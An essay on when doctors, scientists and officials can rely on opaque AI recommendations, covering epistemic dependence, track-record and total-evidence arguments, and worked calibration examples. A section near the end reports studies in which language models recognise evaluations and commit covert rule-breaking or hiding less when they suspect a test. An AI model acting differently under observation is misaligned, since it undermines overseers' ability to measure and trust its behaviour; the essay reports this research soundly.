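# Relying on AI recommendations that no one can inspect, in science, medicine and public policy

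## What it means to rely on a recommendation no one can inspect

AI systems now read medical scans, forecast the weather, estimate which defendants will reoffend and produce scientific results. Many of them reach their outputs by steps that no one can follow, not even the people who built them. The doctors, judges, officials and scientists who use these systems must decide when to act on an output, usually without being able to check the reasoning behind it. Part of this problem is older than AI, since people have always relied on experts whose work they could not check.

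Breast screening is one example. In May 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised Allix5, a program from the company Clairity that estimates a woman's future risk of breast cancer from her mammogram alone. According to the agency's summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Allix5* (2025), the program takes four standard X-ray views and gives the percentage probability that a woman with no known breast cancer will develop the disease or be diagnosed with it within five years. The radiologist reads the images before considering this number. The program uses subtle features of the image that correlate with later cancer, according to Fierce Healthcare's *FDA clears first AI tool for breast cancer risk prediction*.

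Suppose Clairity's program estimates a 6% risk for a woman whose mammogram looked unremarkable. The radiologist cannot see which features raised the estimate or repeat the calculation by eye. She does know how accurate the program was on past cases with known outcomes. Clairity's main study covered 77,511 old mammograms from 44,112 patients. She has to decide whether that evidence is enough to act on.

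### Depending on work one has not checked

Philosophers call her situation epistemic dependence, which means relying on another person or system for a belief one cannot check. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argued that people hold most of their beliefs this way. He believed that smoking causes lung cancer and that relativity physics is correct, but he had the evidence for neither. He doubted that he could ever get the evidence for relativity, because he had struggled with first-year calculus.

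Hardwig considered an expert, A, who has evidence for a claim, and a second person, B, who has none but has good reasons to think that A has good reasons to believe it. B may be unable to carry out A's inquiry, judge its quality or even understand it. Hardwig held that B's belief in the claim is still rational. Otherwise, the more a society found out, the less rational its members would become, because each would hold a smaller share of the evidence. Someone who insisted on checking everything personally would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than someone who deferred.

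Experts also have to trust others within their own fields. Hardwig's example is a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. Five groups in different places then worked through about 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47 of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in their own paper came about.

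So the radiologist's dependence on something she has not checked is not unusual, or scandalous in itself. But Hardwig's account applies only partly to software. He insisted that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence. The radiologist can appeal to the FDA, which examined Clairity's study, but there may be nobody at the end of that chain who knows why a certain texture in the image goes with later cancer. There is a record of how often the program's past scores matched what happened, which is evidence, often good evidence, of the program's general reliability, but little evidence about this woman's scan.

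Hardwig also said that a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. It makes little sense to suspect a program of these things, but it is reasonable to suspect the company that sells it.

### Three sources of opacity

Humphreys (2009) gave the standard definition of opacity in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know everything about the process that bears on whether to believe its result. A laboratory instrument can therefore be opaque to the biologist who uses it but transparent to the engineer who designed it, and the biologist could in principle learn what the engineer knows. Humphreys also defined a stronger condition, essential opacity, in which a person could never know everything relevant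 because of the kind of creature that person is. He thought that most simulations already met this condition because their computations are too fast and too numerous for any person or group to reproduce or understand.

A system is opaque when its users cannot follow how it gets from input to output. This can happen for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

One reason is complexity. Allix5 is a deep-learning model, so its builders did not write rules for recognising risk. Instead, a training procedure adjusted a very large set of numbers until the outputs fitted past cases. Anyone may look at these numbers, but they are not recognisable as reasons. In *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, Koskinen (2023) gives an example of how little even specialists may see. A group of researchers designed a small, garish printed patch that makes image-recognition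 software classify almost any scene containing it as a toaster. The patch worked across different programs, camera angles and lighting, and why it worked is still not entirely clear. The researchers found the fault by testing the software rather than by inspecting the model.

Commercial secrecy is another source of opacity. A company may sell a risk score based on a short formula that a patient or defendant could follow in ten minutes, but decline to publish it. This opacity is of Humphreys' weaker kind, because somebody knows the formula and a court or regulator could order its release. Secrecy and complexity often occur together. The FDA requires the maker of a program like Allix5 to file a technical description of the algorithm, so the agency can see more than the radiologist does. Even if the maker published everything, the model would still be too complex for her to follow.

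The remaining source of opacity, the explanations that some systems give for their outputs, is harder to spot because it looks like a solution. Engineers often produce these explanations by building a second, simpler model that imitates the first one's results. As Koskinen points out, nothing guarantees that the simpler model reached a result in the same way as the original. The same doubt applies to a chatbot that writes out its reasons, since those reasons are themselves an output and may not match whatever produced the answer. A user who reads them may wrongly feel that the system is no longer opaque.

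Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, observes that human minds are opaque to one another, and partly to themselves, and that governments have lived for centuries with bureaucracies they cannot survey. That seems right, so opacity alone is not a sufficient reason to refuse a recommendation. But an AI system can be more opaque than a human expert. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, notes that human experts share methods and standards with their colleagues, who can therefore reconstruct much of an expert's reasoning and notice when it is incoherent. Colleagues can do much less of this when a system gives them only a percentage.

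### Reliance and trust

In everyday speech, people say they trust software, doctors and bridges. Many philosophers distinguish trust from reliance, as Annette Baier did in 1986, and Koskinen adopts this distinction. Relying on something risks disappointment, whereas trusting someone risks betrayal, and only someone who can take responsibility for their actions can betray anybody. A person who crosses a bridge relies on the bridge and trusts the engineers. Some writers also apply "trust" to machines, but the stricter usage is useful in practice because it separates the machine from the people who can take responsibility for it.

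If Allix5 gives a woman a low score and she develops cancer two years later, the program has made an error but has not wronged her. Any complaint she has is against people, such as a doctor who skipped a sensible check or a company that overstated its results. But everyone may have behaved properly, and the score may have been one of the program's expected errors. Koskinen, who argues that science needs trust between accountable people, worries about this kind of case, in which people depend on a system that no one understands well enough to answer for in full.

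### Who decides

People often conflate predictions, recommendations and decisions when they talk about "AI decisions". A prediction is a claim about what is or will be true, such as that a woman has a 6% risk. A recommendation is a claim about what to do, such as that she should have an extra scan. A decision settles what happens, as when the doctor orders the scan or the woman declines it.

Allix5 predicts risk, but its authorisation rules out care recommendations. Doctors compare its score with risk thresholds in published guidelines. Turning a prediction into a recommendation requires a judgement about how many unnecessary scans are worth one earlier diagnosis, and even a perfectly accurate prediction doesn't provide that judgement. Yet a score can start to function as a recommendation without anyone remarking on it. The FDA's summary treats every score above 5% as high risk, so if a clinic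 has a rule that high-risk women get extra imaging, a score above 5% is in effect a recommendation for imaging.

Deference means adopting a system's recommendation in place of one's own judgement. How much room people have to defer depends on how their institution arranges the work.

In the mildest arrangement, the system only advises the person who decides. AuntMinnie's *NCCN updates breast cancer screening guidelines* shows a mammogram with three software prompts, two with a suspicion score of 35% and one with 10%. Human readers then chose which areas, if any, warranted recalling the patient. Three years of follow-up confirmed that the mammogram was normal, so anyone who had followed the prompts would have recalled a healthy woman.

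The system can also sort cases for human review. A screening programme might use software to score every mammogram, then send those with low scores to one radiologist and those with high scores to two. Radiologists still make each diagnosis, but the software's score determines how much scrutiny each mammogram gets.

The system can also make the decision itself. Lange mentions trading algorithms, which place orders too fast for a person to approve each one.

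Sorting, advising and deciding are less distinct than their names suggest. When no one reviews the cases a system scores low, the system is deciding those cases, not just sorting them. A system that advises also has more power than its formal role implies if busy staff never contradict it.

### What "accurate" means

Claims that a system is accurate, or more accurate than a doctor, can refer to several measurements. A hypothetical clinic shows how these measurements can give different results.

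In a hypothetical group of 1,000 women, 20 will develop breast cancer within five years, a share similar to that in Clairity's study (a little over 2%). A program flags 100 of the women as high risk, including 12 of the 20 who will develop cancer.

- **Sensitivity** is the share of true cases that the program flags: 12 out of 20, or 60%.
- **Specificity** is the share of the others that it correctly leaves alone. Of the 980 women who will stay free of cancer it flagged 88 and passed over 892, so specificity is 91%.

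If the clinic lowers the score at which it flags a woman, one figure improves and the other worsens, because the clinic will flag more of the 20 women who will get cancer but also more of the 980 who won't. Neither figure gives the chance that a flagged woman will get cancer, which is what she will want to know. That chance is 12 in 100.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If the program gave each of the 100 flagged women a score of 12%, it was well calibrated for that group. If it gave each of them 25%, it was badly calibrated, even though it flagged the same women and had the same sensitivity and specificity. A program can therefore rank people well by risk while giving them inaccurate probabilities.

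Allix5 shows the same separation between ranking and calibration. It scored 0.70 on ranking in Clairity's study, which means that, given one woman who later developed cancer and one who did not, it gave the higher score to the right one about 70% of the time. Chance would give 50%, so the ranking is useful but far from perfect. On calibration, according to the summary that Innolitics reproduces, the program was acceptable overall, but scores above 5% call for caution, and those above 10% in particular may considerably overstate the risk. The radiologist's 6% score is in the range that calls for caution. The FDA notes in its order that a falsely high score could lead to additional imaging that the patient does not need. Language models have a related weakness. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Schliesser quotes, complains that AI tools tend to present every answer as certain, so that a mathematician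 cannot tell a firm result from a guess.

All these figures describe the cases in the test. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system learned from and those it is now used on. The made-up program might be moved to a second clinic, where patients are younger and only 5 women in 1,000 will develop cancer. If its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it will flag 3 of those 5, along with about 89 women who will stay healthy. A flagged woman's real risk is then roughly 3%, but the unchanged software still gives her a score of 12%, almost four times too high.

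That is a mild shift, because only the mix of patients changed. New equipment or different anatomy can also make the ranking less accurate. Allix5 accepts images from two models of mammography machine, both from one manufacturer. Even a long track record can include too few patients like the one being assessed. Allix5's effectiveness in women with breast implants has not been demonstrated, because the study included 1,738 mammograms from such women, cancer followed in only 21 cases, and the estimate was too imprecise to support a conclusion.

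### Four positions

Writers who accept everything above still disagree about when people should follow an opaque system.

Some hold that people should follow whichever judge, human or machine, has the better track record, and let its verdict replace their own reasoning. Lange defends the total-evidence view, which holds that people should give the system's output heavy weight but consider it alongside their other reasons. Others would permit reliance only if someone understands the system well enough to answer for it. Those who put contestability first hold that people affected by a decision must be able to learn the reasons for it and challenge them, however accurate the system is.

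These positions differ over facts as well as values. Full deference looks best if AI improves real decisions by a wide margin and people who override its recommendations mostly make matters worse. The total-evidence view requires experts who can recognize a wrong recommendation; otherwise, their own reasons add little except noise. The demand for someone who understands the system is somewhat weaker where others can check a result without following the reasoning behind it. Explanations matter to anyone who wants to challenge a decision if they help people tell sound outputs from faulty ones. Any argument from a track record depends on whether accuracy measured on past patients, defendants or weather holds up when conditions change.

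## The case for following whichever judge is more accurate

The argument for full deference comes from political philosophy. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that one person's authority over others is normally justified when they comply better with the reasons that apply to them by following that person's instructions than by working from those reasons themselves (quoted in Keren, *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*). The instructions then replace their own reasons rather than adding to them, which philosophers call preemption.

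Raz gives the example of a person deciding whether to sell some shares. All she knows about the financial expert advising her is that he makes the right decision more often than she does. If she gave his advice a lot of weight but sometimes followed her own view instead, her error rate would fall but stay above his. She can match him only by replacing her judgement with his every time.

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended this from actions to beliefs in her book *Epistemic Authority* (2012). In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), she summarises her view that I should let another person's belief replace my own reasons if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to form a true belief, and avoid a false one, by believing what that person believes than by trying to work it out myself. My reason for deferring depends on the source rather than on what the source claims. Baril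 explains in a review of the book, also titled *Epistemic Authority*, that if the authority had believed the opposite, I would have had reason to believe the opposite too.

The radiologist with a risk program could use the same argument:

1. She wants her answers to a certain kind of question to be right as often as possible.
2. The system answers questions of that kind correctly more often than she does.
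3. Its track record gives her good evidence of this.
4. If she sometimes lets her own view win when they disagree, she will be right less often than the system.
5. So she should adopt its answer every time and stop counting her own reasons for or against it.

Lange uses the term "AI preemptionism" for the view that a reliable system's output should replace its user's reasons in this way. He rejects it because he thinks opacity strengthens the usual objections to preemption, but he also explains its appeal. Some programs built for narrow tasks do not tire or share human cognitive biases, and they have no careers to protect. Developers can also improve them faster than a doctor gains experience.

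Some philosophers doubt that software can be an authority, though Zagzebski counted satellite navigation as one. On most accounts, giving testimony requires an intention to communicate, and Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, presumes that current AI systems have no such mental states. He proposes treating them as if they were human witnesses when that helps to answer a question about reliance. The track-record argument doesn't depend on this dispute, because its premises are only about how often each judge is right.

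### A thousand cases

An invented example shows how much the argument gets right. A doctor and a system each answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. The system answers 900 correctly and the doctor 800. Their errors are independent, so the doctor is no more likely to be wrong on a case the system gets wrong than on any other.

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
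|---|---|---|
| **System right** | 720 | 180 |
| **System wrong** | 80 | 20 |

The doctor and the system disagree in 260 cases, and the system is right in 180 of those, or 69%. If the doctor always defers, she gets 900 right. If she tosses a coin whenever they disagree, she gets the 720 on which both are right plus about half of the 260, or about 850 in total. Raz warned about this half-measure, which does worse than full deference.

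But a doctor may choose her overrides better than at random. Suppose she overrides the system in 100 of the 260 cases and is right in 60 of them. She gains 60 correct answers and loses 40 that the system had right, so the total rises to 920. Although she is less accurate than the system, she beats it by combining its judgement with her own. Premise 4 is therefore false as a general claim.

The same arithmetic gives a rule. Suppose she overrides *n* times and is right *r* times. With only two possible answers, every successful override turns an error into a correct answer, and every failed one does the reverse. The number of correct answers is

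900 + *r* − (*n* − *r*) = 900 + 2*r* − *n*,

which is greater than 900 only if *r* is more than half of *n*. So overrides help only if they are right more than half the time.

That standard is harder to meet than it may sound, even for a doctor who is right 80% of the time. Her 80% covers all 1,000 cases, and in most of them the system agrees with her. When they disagree, she is right only 31% of the time. If she picked 100 of the disagreements at random and overrode the system in each, the total would fall to about 862. To do better than the system, she has to recognise which disagreements it gets wrong. Court records can show whether bail judges who overrule a risk score manage this.

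The room for improvement also depends on how many mistakes the two judges share. If the system erred only in cases where the doctor erred too, they would disagree in 100 cases and the system would be right in all of them, so no override could help. A hospital can't tell from the two accuracy figures alone how much the mistakes overlap, so it has to examine the cases where the doctor and the system disagree.

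The one-half rule also assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad, and Keren notes that Raz's argument needs a similar assumption. In screening, this is often false. Suppose that missing a cancer is ten times as bad as recalling a healthy woman, and the system advises against recall. The doctor should then recall the woman if she thinks the chance of cancer is above about 9%. She would be wrong in most of these overrides but still do more good than harm. To cancel a recall that the system advised, she would need to be more than about 91% sure that the woman was healthy.

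### Where better overrides could come from

Raz's investor knew only that the expert was usually better. She had no way to tell when to override the expert, so Raz's advice to defer completely is sound in her case. A user who knows more may be able to tell. Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* gives a separate argument for full deference that helps show which additional knowledge matters.

Grundmann's example is a pupil who learns that Einstein denied that any two events are either simultaneous or not. This seems absurd to her, given her everyday experience. But Einstein had everyday experience too, and had taken it into account. If she adds her own experience to his verdict, she counts the same evidence twice and moves away from the judgement of someone who weighed all of it more skilfully. Grundmann compares this to learning that a red lamp is shining on an object that looks red, after which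 the colour, however vivid, is no longer evidence about the object.

When a system is more accurate than its users, they have good reason not to reject an output merely because it seems absurd. Grundmann gives the example of a rope tied tightly around the equator. If the rope were 12 metres longer, most people would guess that the gap between rope and ground would be almost nothing, but it would be about 1.9 metres all the way round. An accurate system will sometimes give answers that seem just as wrong to its users, and they may gain the most from those answers.

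Grundmann's argument applies only under three conditions, however. The layperson must have no reason to think that she holds relevant evidence the expert lacks, the expert must be judging within the field, and the evidence must not allow several equally rational answers. Grundmann thinks that laypeople facing human experts usually meet these conditions, but a doctor using a program often doesn't meet the first. Clairity's program analyzes four X-ray views. The radiologist may also know that the patient has found a lump or that her sister had breast cancer at 35, which the program hasn't taken into account. Under Grundmann's argument, the radiologist should therefore discount her own reading of the same image, where the program has the better record, but has no reason to discount facts that the image doesn't contain.

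### More accurate may not be accurate enough

Keren accepts that people should often let an authority's judgement replace their own, but he thinks the track-record argument fails to show this. One of his objections is that a better judge may still be a bad one. In his example, Al is very likely to be wrong on some question, and a student called Sue is slightly less likely to be wrong. Knowing this doesn't justify Al in believing what Sue says. Keren thinks action is different because people who have to act are justified in taking the best option available. A clinic that must treat a patient today may therefore have good grounds to follow the better of two mediocre judges without having good grounds to believe that judge's diagnosis.

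He also points out that Raz's investor can only sell or not sell, whereas a person deciding what to believe can also suspend judgement. In the invented example, the doctor and the system agree in 740 cases and are right in 720 of them, or 97%. If the doctor accepts an answer only when they agree, her errors fall from 100 to 20. She also gives up 180 correct answers, so the policy makes sense only if errors are much worse than open questions. In a hospital, suspending judgement might mean asking another radiologist or ordering another test.

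Zagzebski replied that the authority can also withhold judgement, and that a person who follows the authority in this too will still have the better record. She granted that someone who cares more about avoiding falsehood than about gaining truth should withhold judgement more often. Her reply works less well for software. A program can report that it is unsure, but it cannot take into account a doctor's opinion that it never receives. The doctor's disagreement is itself a sign of possible error, and a doctor who defers completely ignores it.

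### Reliability without reasons

Keren also thinks that an authority cannot create good reasons for a belief, only pass on reasons she already has. That describes Hardwig's physicists well, but a deep-learning model has no recognisable reasons to pass on.

Reliabilists avoid this difficulty by denying that justification requires reasons of this kind. The philosopher Alvin Goldman held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. He compared such a process to a reliable espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine, unlike a lucky cup from a bad one, makes another good cup likely, whether or not the drinker understands how the machine works.

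Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply reliabilism to the kind of opaque computer simulation Humphreys described. They argue that scientists are justified in believing a simulation's results if it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Unlike traditional reliabilists, they also expect scientists to have reasons for trusting the methods that establish this reliability.

Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence. The first is verification and validation, which means checking that the program solves its equations correctly and comparing its results with measurements. The second is robustness analysis, in which researchers build models with different structures and see whether they give the same result. Durán and Formanek describe a comparison of two epidemic simulations, one that represented the people of Italy individually and one that modelled linked populations.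 If such different models agree, the result is less likely to come from a quirk of one of them. The third source is the history of successes and failures with similar methods. The fourth is expert judgement, which they consider weak on its own because it can be idiosyncratic.

These sources do not all carry over easily to AI. Scientists can check whether a climate simulation's code solves the equations they chose, but a program trained on mammograms contains no equations for how a tumour grows, so they must rely mostly on comparing its outputs with what happened to patients. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, acknowledge that the list needs adjusting for medical AI but defend the same basic view. They argue that if a program reliably calculates the right chemotherapy doses, hospital staff are justified in trusting a dose it gives. Doctors already operate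 MRI scanners whose workings they cannot fully explain, and they remain responsible for using them properly.

The philosopher Alex John London made a related argument about treatments in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled explanation of why it works. They have good grounds to, because studies show that patients benefit. London concluded that doctors should require the same kind of evidence for AI, and that patients could suffer if hospitals chose a less accurate system because it was easier to explain.

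This comparison is a strong answer to anyone who thinks doctors can never rely on what they don't understand, but it also sets a standard that many AI systems have yet to meet. A drug trial compares what happens to patients who receive the drug with what happens to those who don't. Many AI track records show only that a program's outputs matched past diagnoses or outcomes, not that patients do better when doctors follow the program. A tablet is also the same in every hospital, while a program may be less accurate in a new hospital because the patients or data differ from those it was developed on. Durán and Jongsma themselves note that IBM's cancer-treatment adviser, Watson for Oncology, was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

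Reliabilism doesn't justify full deference either. Durán and Jongsma describe a program that predicts a dangerous infection in premature babies. Two doctors may both believe its estimate and want to put safety first, yet one gives antibiotics at once while the other waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. The program's reliability doesn't settle which of them is right. Durán and Jongsma conclude that doctors should not follow even a reliable system's recommendations blindly.

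### Averages and kinds of case

A system that is more accurate overall may be less accurate for some patients. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 invented scans come from women with breast implants. The totals could break down like this:

| | System right | Doctor right |
|---|---|---|
| 900 women without implants | 850 | 720 |
| 100 women with implants | 50 | 80 |
| **All 1,000** | **900** | **800** |

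The system is right in 90% of cases overall, but it is no better than chance for women with implants. A doctor who always defers to it gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, while one who defers only for women without implants gets 930.

A defender of deference can accept this and say that people should follow whichever judge is more accurate on the kind of case in front of them. I think this is the best version of the position, but it requires more evidence, because each division of the cases leaves fewer on which to measure accuracy. Clairity's study had too few cancers among women with implants to support a conclusion about them. Every patient also belongs to many groups, and the better judge for women with implants may not be the better judge for women under 50. Lackey (2016) argues in *To preempt or not to preempt* that neither replacing one's own reasons with an authority's nor adding the two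 together should be a general policy, even for a particular type of case. The invented numbers support the same conclusion, since the best policy changes with what the user knows about the cases.

The record must also come from conditions like those in which people will use the system. Durán and Formanek include this requirement in validation, which engineers define in terms of a model's intended uses. A weather model with an excellent record in ordinary summers may have almost no record in unprecedented heat.

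### Systems that recognise tests

Some AI systems can make a test record misleading even when the test cases closely resemble real ones, because they can detect that they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and had language models classify them. The best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92 on the ranking measure that gave Clairity's program 0.70.

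Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, worked with OpenAI to study whether recognising a test changes how a model behaves. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), they trained models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user. In tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers found that this awareness made covert actions rarer, so some of the improvement may have come from models recognising the tests. Anthropic reported a similar pattern soon afterwards in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When its researchers suppressed internal activity linked to recognising tests, the model behaved worse in some tests.

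These experiments measured honesty and rule-following, not the accuracy of diagnoses or forecasts. They also tested language models, which read instructions and descriptions of their situation, so the results give little reason to worry about a program that turns four X-ray views into a percentage. They give more reason to worry about a language model that advises doctors or officials, especially if its training rewarded it for doing well on tests.

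For such a model, the third premise of the track-record argument is doubtful. Suppose the model answers 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly and identifies all of them as test questions. This record shows how accurate it is on questions it identifies as tests. Its accuracy on real questions might be the same, but the record cannot show that. Another 10,000 test questions would not help if the model identified those as tests too.

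One reply is to build the track record in real use. A hospital can run a system on current patients, keep its outputs from the doctors, and later compare them with what happened. Because the cases are real, the model has no artificial test to detect, and the comparison also covers the hospital's own equipment and patients. This is much better evidence for deferring to the system than a score from a test set.

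However, a hospital checking a program's predictions of five-year cancer risk has to wait five years, and by then the company may have replaced the program with a version that has no such record. Some outcomes also stay hidden, because a woman who is not called back for more tests will not have a biopsy, and a cancer that both the doctor and the system missed may not show up for years. Once doctors act on the scores, the record becomes harder to interpret, because a correct warning will look like a false alarm if it leads to treatment that prevents the disease.

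## The case for treating the recommendation as one piece of evidence

A doctor may know something about a particular patient that no track record reflects. This is one reason Lange rejects full deference. He argues that opacity makes three objections that philosophers had already raised against deferring to human experts more serious.

One problem is that deference becomes uncritical. An expert can overlook something that a layperson knows, and a layperson who has set her own reasons aside won't correct the mistake. She can ask a human specialist whether he knew about the lump, but she can't ask a program that only returns a percentage. Lange thinks that because the program has a good record, she will be tempted to assume that its output already reflects her reasons. She may then discount them more thoroughly than she would for a human.

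Deference can also entrench people's errors. Someone raised to trust a bad authority over her own reasons has little means of discovering that it is bad. Lange argues that AI systems lack the signs, such as incoherence or hesitation, that sometimes expose a bad human authority, and that some systems also shape what their users see. The second concern fits news feeds and chatbots better than a mammogram program, which doesn't influence what else the radiologist reads. As for the first, a program can convey doubt through a well-calibrated score of 50%, which is more precise than the way most human experts express it. But the radiologist can't tell from that score whether the case is truly uncertain or the program handles that kind of image badly.

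Lange's remaining objection is that people who defer lose their own grounds for belief. A patient who adopts a specialist's diagnosis can usually recover some of the reasoning behind it, but a doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an unexplained output gives up her grounds and gets no others in return. A reliabilist would answer, correctly, that the track record is itself a ground. But it gives her no reasoning to check if a later test contradicts the diagnosis. If she had reasoned from the symptoms, she could look for the step that went wrong.

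### Deference with four exceptions

On Lange's total-evidence view, the output joins the user's own reasons instead of replacing them. He turns this into a rule. She should withhold or reconsider her deference if any of these conditions holds:

- the claim lies outside the system's validated domain;
- evidence suggests that the system is biased or makes recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable authority, human or AI, disagrees;
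- she has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise, she defers.

That last step brings Lange closer to his opponents than the name of his view suggests. In a routine case, his doctor does exactly what a doctor who defers fully does. Someone who thinks people should follow whichever judge is better on the kind of case at hand could also accept the conditions about domain and recurring error. The serious disagreement is over what the doctor should do with her own evidence.

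*Calibrated Epistemic Deference to Conversational AI in Mental Healthcare* (Lange, 2026), a later paper, is closer to weighing in the ordinary sense. It makes the weight of an output proportional to the system's demonstrated reliability and sensitive to context. Lange also objects that psychotherapy is supposed to develop a patient's self-knowledge and critical reflection, and that a patient who lets a chatbot's verdict replace her own reasons exercises neither, even if the verdict is right.

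Lange also thinks his rule keeps experts in practice, because they have to watch for the four conditions. He concedes that few current systems deserve any deference. To deserve it, a system would need sustained accuracy, continuing reliability checks, and a way for users to detect when one of the conditions holds. The rule is not much help to users who cannot detect this.

### Whether a user can tell when an exception applies

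Users can check the domain most easily when someone has described it in terms of things they can see. A radiologist knows which machine took the images and whether the patient has implants, so she can compare both with the FDA's summary of Allix5. A difference she can't see, such as a change in how the machine processes its images, is harder for her to check. The user of a general-purpose chatbot may find no stated domain to check.

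One doctor can't detect most recurring errors. Suppose a radiologist reads mammograms from 5,000 women a year, 2% of whom will develop cancer within five years, and a program misses 40% of those cancers. In one group, which makes up a twentieth of her patients, it misses 60%. Of the five cancers in that group, the program will miss three instead of the two she would have expected, and she won't know this for five years. Even then, one extra miss could easily be chance. A regulator that pooled the records of 100 such radiologists would see 300 misses where it expected 200, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. So this condition is one for institutions to apply.

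Under Lange's rule, a doctor who sees another authority disagree with the system has to judge whether that authority is comparably reliable. If the system outperforms most radiologists, most of her colleagues don't qualify, and she can disregard their dissent. That requirement seems too strict, because in the earlier example of 1,000 scans, the system was right on 90% of all scans but only 69% of those where a less accurate doctor disagreed with it. A second AI system would qualify more often, though two programs that learned from the same images may share the same faults.

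The condition about the user's own evidence is the hardest to apply, because the user has to know what the system took into account. Sometimes the list of inputs is enough to tell, as with family history, which Clairity's program never receives. For a pale spot on the image, the list shows only that the program could have used it. Even a fact missing from the inputs may be partly reflected in them. A lump that the patient can feel may also show on the X-ray, so the program may already have used part of the evidence the doctor is about to add.

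Lange suggests that the user can give the system her reason and ask for an updated assessment, or weigh the reason against the output herself. Clairity's program cannot accept a remark about a patient's sister. A language model can, but its second answer may depend on how the user phrases the remark, so it is no longer a separate opinion.

### Counting a finding twice

In an invented example, a system gives a patient a 20% probability of having a disease. The doctor has a finding that occurs in half of people with the disease and a tenth of those without it, so its likelihood ratio is 5.

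Suppose first that the system lacked the finding, and that the finding is just as informative among patients with this score as among patients in general. Of 1,000 patients who score 20%, 200 have the disease and 800 do not. The finding turns up in 100 of the 200 and in 80 of the 800. Among those 180 patients, the probability of disease is 100/180, or about 56%. Doctors can get the same answer from odds, the chance of disease divided by the chance of no disease:

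0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25

0.25 × 5 = 1.25

1.25 / (1 + 1.25) ≈ 0.56

If the system had already used the finding, the 20% includes it, and the doctor should not adjust for it again. Without the finding, the odds would have been 0.25 / 5 = 0.05, a probability of about 5%, and the finding raised this to 20%. If the doctor multiplies the odds by 5 again, she gets a probability of 56%. If her hospital treats patients above 50%, she will treat someone whose chance of disease is only 20%.

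The screen looks the same to her in both situations. In intermediate cases, the system picked up part of what the finding shows. If the finding is only twice as common in ill patients as in healthy ones *with the same score*, the right answer is 33%. She needs this ratio, but no textbook contains it because it depends on the program. A hospital could estimate it by taking past patients who scored about 20%, dividing them by whether they had the finding, and counting how many in each group turned out to be ill.

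Suppose she has no such figures and thinks it equally likely that the system used the finding fully or not at all. Her best estimate is then 38%, halfway between the 20% she would keep by deferring fully and the 56% she would reach by simply adding her evidence. The total-evidence view is right about this case in principle, but applying it requires her to judge how an opaque system used the finding, and she may have little basis for doing so.

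### When weighing loses accuracy

A defender of full deference can accept all of this and reply that a doctor who combines the evidence badly may still make fewer errors if she sets aside her own reasons and follows the recommendation.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, built a mathematical model of this problem. A human and an AI each see some of a common pool of clues about an unknown quantity. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the human already has. A human who allows correctly for the overlap never loses accuracy by seeing the AI's output. One who treats the output as independent of her own information counts the shared clues twice, and her average squared error is

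1/*T* + 2λ*a*/*T*²,

where *a* is the precision of the AI's signal (how closely it clusters around the truth) and *T* is the sum of three precisions: the AI's, the human's and that of their background knowledge.

Setting all three precisions to 1 makes the human and the AI equally good. The formulas then give these errors:

| Overlap | Human alone or AI alone | Human with AI, weighing ideally | Human with AI, double counting |
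|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.378 |
| 80% | 0.500 | 0.474 | 0.511 |

If the two sources overlap little, double counting does almost no harm, and the human should certainly use both. She does slightly worse than if she had never seen the AI's output when the overlap is large, and even ideal weighing would have helped her little. Amin and colleagues also show that if the AI keeps improving while the human keeps double counting, the AI alone eventually does better than the human and AI together.

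Double counting is one danger, and the rule for combining judgments can be another. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) studied fixed rules for turning the probabilities of several well-calibrated judges into a yes-or-no answer, such as averaging the probabilities or following the more confident judge. They proved that any such rule will sometimes be less accurate than the *worst* judge, unless it practically always follows the same one.

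This sounds implausible, but 35 invented patients are enough to show how it happens:

| Doctor's probability | System's probability | Patients | Number who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 2 | 0 |
| 60% | 10% | 3 | 3 |
| 10% | 60% | 3 | 3 |
| 10% | 10% | 27 | 0 |

Both judges are perfectly calibrated. Each gives five patients a 60% chance of being ill, and three of them are; each gives the other thirty a 10% chance, and three of them are. If each judge calls a patient ill above 50%, each makes five errors. The judges disagree on all six ill patients, so averaging gives those patients 35% and misses them. It also flags the two healthy patients to whom both judges gave 60%, which makes eight errors. Following the more confident judge also produces eight. But anyone who had seen the table could classify all 35 patients correctly by calling a patient ill when, and only when, the judges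 disagree.

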